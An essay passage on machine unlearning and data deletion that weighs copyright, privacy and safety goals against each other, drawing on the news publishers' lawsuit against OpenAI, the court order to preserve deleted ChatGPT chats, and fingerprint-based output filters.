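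The news publishers' case against OpenAI could change the copyright column. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that in early November publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a full trial. According to PayAuthors' summary, OpenAI says in a brief opposing the publishers' motion that its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI is making this argument about its own product, and the court has not ruled on it.

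Taken at face value, 24 in 20 million is 1.2 per million conversations, or about 12,000 in every 10 billion. A court could see that as a negligible rate or as thousands of infringements. The figure would not cover paraphrased plots or what a determined person could extract from the weights. The same rate would be far more serious for dangerous knowledge, because 12,000 sets of working instructions for a biological weapon would be intolerable, whereas 12,000 recitations of news articles might lead to damages.

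### Filters that store what they block

A filter must recognise what it blocks, so the operator may have to keep the information that someone asked it to erase. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could find and delete copies that others had shared without consent.

Some unlearning methods also require keeping a copy of the data they are meant to remove. Ren and colleagues describe systems that store all of this data in a separate database and search it whenever a user sends a prompt. If the search finds a match, the system instructs the model to keep the matter confidential, which makes the model appear to have forgotten it.

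Changing the weights does not necessarily avoid this. Ren and colleagues review work that compared a model's internal activations for data it had been trained to forget, data it was meant to keep, and data it had never seen. After gradient ascent, the activations for the kept and unseen data were still similar, while those for the forgotten data formed a distinct cluster. In a related test, adding a question about forgotten data to an ordinary question made the model fail the ordinary one too. The training had apparently taught the model to treat the forgotten material as a signal to stop answering, so the weights contained something like a blocklist.

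Developers can solve much of this problem with fingerprints, which are short codes computed from each protected passage. A program stores only the codes and checks whether text in an answer produces the same ones. A Bloom filter does this compactly, but it may occasionally block an unprotected passage because its codes happen to match. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that news publishers allege that, soon after The New York Times sued, OpenAI added a "Bloom" filter that detected and logged repeated text in outputs.

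Fingerprints work well for lyrics because nobody can reconstruct a verse by trying every possible combination of words. But an ordinary computer can calculate the fingerprints of all ten million seven-digit phone numbers in seconds and see which one matches, so fingerprints don't protect phone numbers well. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as only the operator has the key. A secret key would not help with a filter that people download and run themselves, like the one Swiss AI plans for Apertus, because every user would need the key.

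A general rule, such as a filter that blocks all private phone numbers, works without a record of the woman's complaint. This is one reason the French authority prefers general rules to blacklists. But such a filter also blocks numbers that people want others to find, unless the developer adds exceptions. A general rule is unlikely to be precise enough for a request about one person's name or one false accusation, so the operator has to keep some information about the person whose data it was asked to remove.

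Safety classifiers raise less of a conflict, because the evaluator does not object to the developer knowing what is dangerous. The developer only has to keep the classifier and its training examples away from attackers, which it could do by storing both securely on its own servers. The woman who wants her data erased might reasonably reject that option.

### Searching for a person in order to forget her

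A developer has to find a person's data before deleting it. Bogen and colleagues note that deletion laws tend to assume an organised record, such as everything linked to a user account, but training data is rarely sorted by person. A search for the woman's number might find three pages. To find every page about her, the developer would need her former names, addresses, employers and perhaps relatives, and would have to distinguish pages about her from pages about other people with the same name.

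Searching for pictures is more intrusive. A developer asked to delete photographs of someone might use face recognition on the whole dataset, which means analysing everyone else's face too. The developer must then decide which photographs to delete, and Bogen and colleagues ask whether the request covers only pictures of that person alone, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. A broader request affects more people who didn't make it.

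The GDPR partly addresses this problem. Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify people for its purposes need not collect extra information just to comply with the regulation, but someone who wants her data erased can supply the information that identifies her. The woman could give the developer her number, and the developer could search for those digits in every common format. It could then delete the search results and its copy of the request once it no longer needs them as evidence.

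That procedure keeps the search small only because her request is small. If she wants every trace of herself removed, the developer has to learn enough about her to recognise every trace. Better search tools can make fewer mistakes, and the developer can restrict who sees the results, but the request itself still requires distinguishing her from everyone else. Filtering all phone numbers or home addresses before training avoids this, because the program does not have to work out whose they are.

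### When a paraphrase is both a success and a failure

Suppose a publisher owns a virology paper, and the developer trains the model to explain its contents without copying its wording. This is close to ideal for copyright, which protects only the wording. If the facts are dangerous, though, a safety evaluator would see little improvement. The same technique would be useless for a private person's medical history.

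Removing the facts would satisfy the evaluator and, for that paper, the publisher. Doing the same for every protected work would go far beyond what copyright requires. A model that lost the facts in every news article and textbook it should not copy would know very little. Bogen and colleagues explain that even removing a specific text can be excessive, because a model may use it lawfully in a parody or a critical discussion. They know of no unlearning method that can tell fair use from unfair use, a distinction courts also find difficult.

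A developer can manage this conflict by labelling each target with the kind of removal it needs. For a lyric, training would reduce the model's recall of the exact wording and keep facts about the song. For a phone number, it would cover the number in every format. For hazardous knowledge, it would cover the procedure in any wording and perhaps some of the related science. If a document has more than one label, the strictest applies, so training would remove the facts in the dangerous virology paper even though copyright doesn't protect them.

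Labels do not make it possible to measure success with a single score. A model's correct answer in new words should usually count as a success in a copyright test, but it may have to count as a failure in a safety test. Kim and Han's measures of forgetting cannot make this distinction because they all depend on the wording of the targeted answer. The results differ because each regime protects something different, so no improvement to the algorithm will remove the difference.

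### The order to keep deleted chats

Copyright litigation can also prevent a company from deleting data that its users want erased. The best-known example, from the news publishers' case against OpenAI, concerns records of conversations rather than the model's weights or original training data. The publishers wanted these records because they could show how often ChatGPT reproduced news articles.

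In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. She asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected that users' wishes and privacy laws around the world might require deletion. By May it had still not said whether it would keep such chats without an order. Wang then directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

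OpenAI normally deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days of a user's request. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company said the order conflicted with its promises to users and called it an overreach. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and most use of OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their prompts and answers.

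Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If that inference is correct, measuring only the remaining chats would understate infringement. But nearly all the users whose chats OpenAI had to keep had nothing to do with the case.

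OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, wherever the users were. As a result, OpenAI was not free to erase a chat deleted in Europe that summer until months later, and there was no set date for erasing one deleted in the United States.

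The parties then argued about how much of the remaining record the publishers could see. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the publishers first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only those conversations involving the publishers' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed this in January 2026. Both thought that conversations unrelated to the articles could also be relevant, for example to OpenAI's fair use defence. They thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order were enough to protect users' privacy.

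Removing details protects users but can damage the evidence. The publishers suing OpenAI allege that the sample contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable, according to Сизов. They also allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations, which it had used internally to study infringement. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish the company for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, as reported in ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

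Engineering can reduce this conflict. OpenAI kept the preserved chats in a separate system and said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open them. A court can order a random sample and set an end date, and a company can remove names before lawyers see anything. But the conflict remains when one person wants a record erased and another needs it to prove infringement. The GDPR allows for this to some extent through its exception for legal claims.

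The same problem can affect training data. If a publisher sues over a song, the developer may have to keep files it would otherwise delete. Anthropic's promise to destroy pirated books is likewise subject to any duty to preserve them as evidence. In the meantime, the developer can stop training on the files and restrict access to them. A company could avoid disputes over chats by never storing them, but then nobody could measure how often its model reproduces an article in ordinary use.
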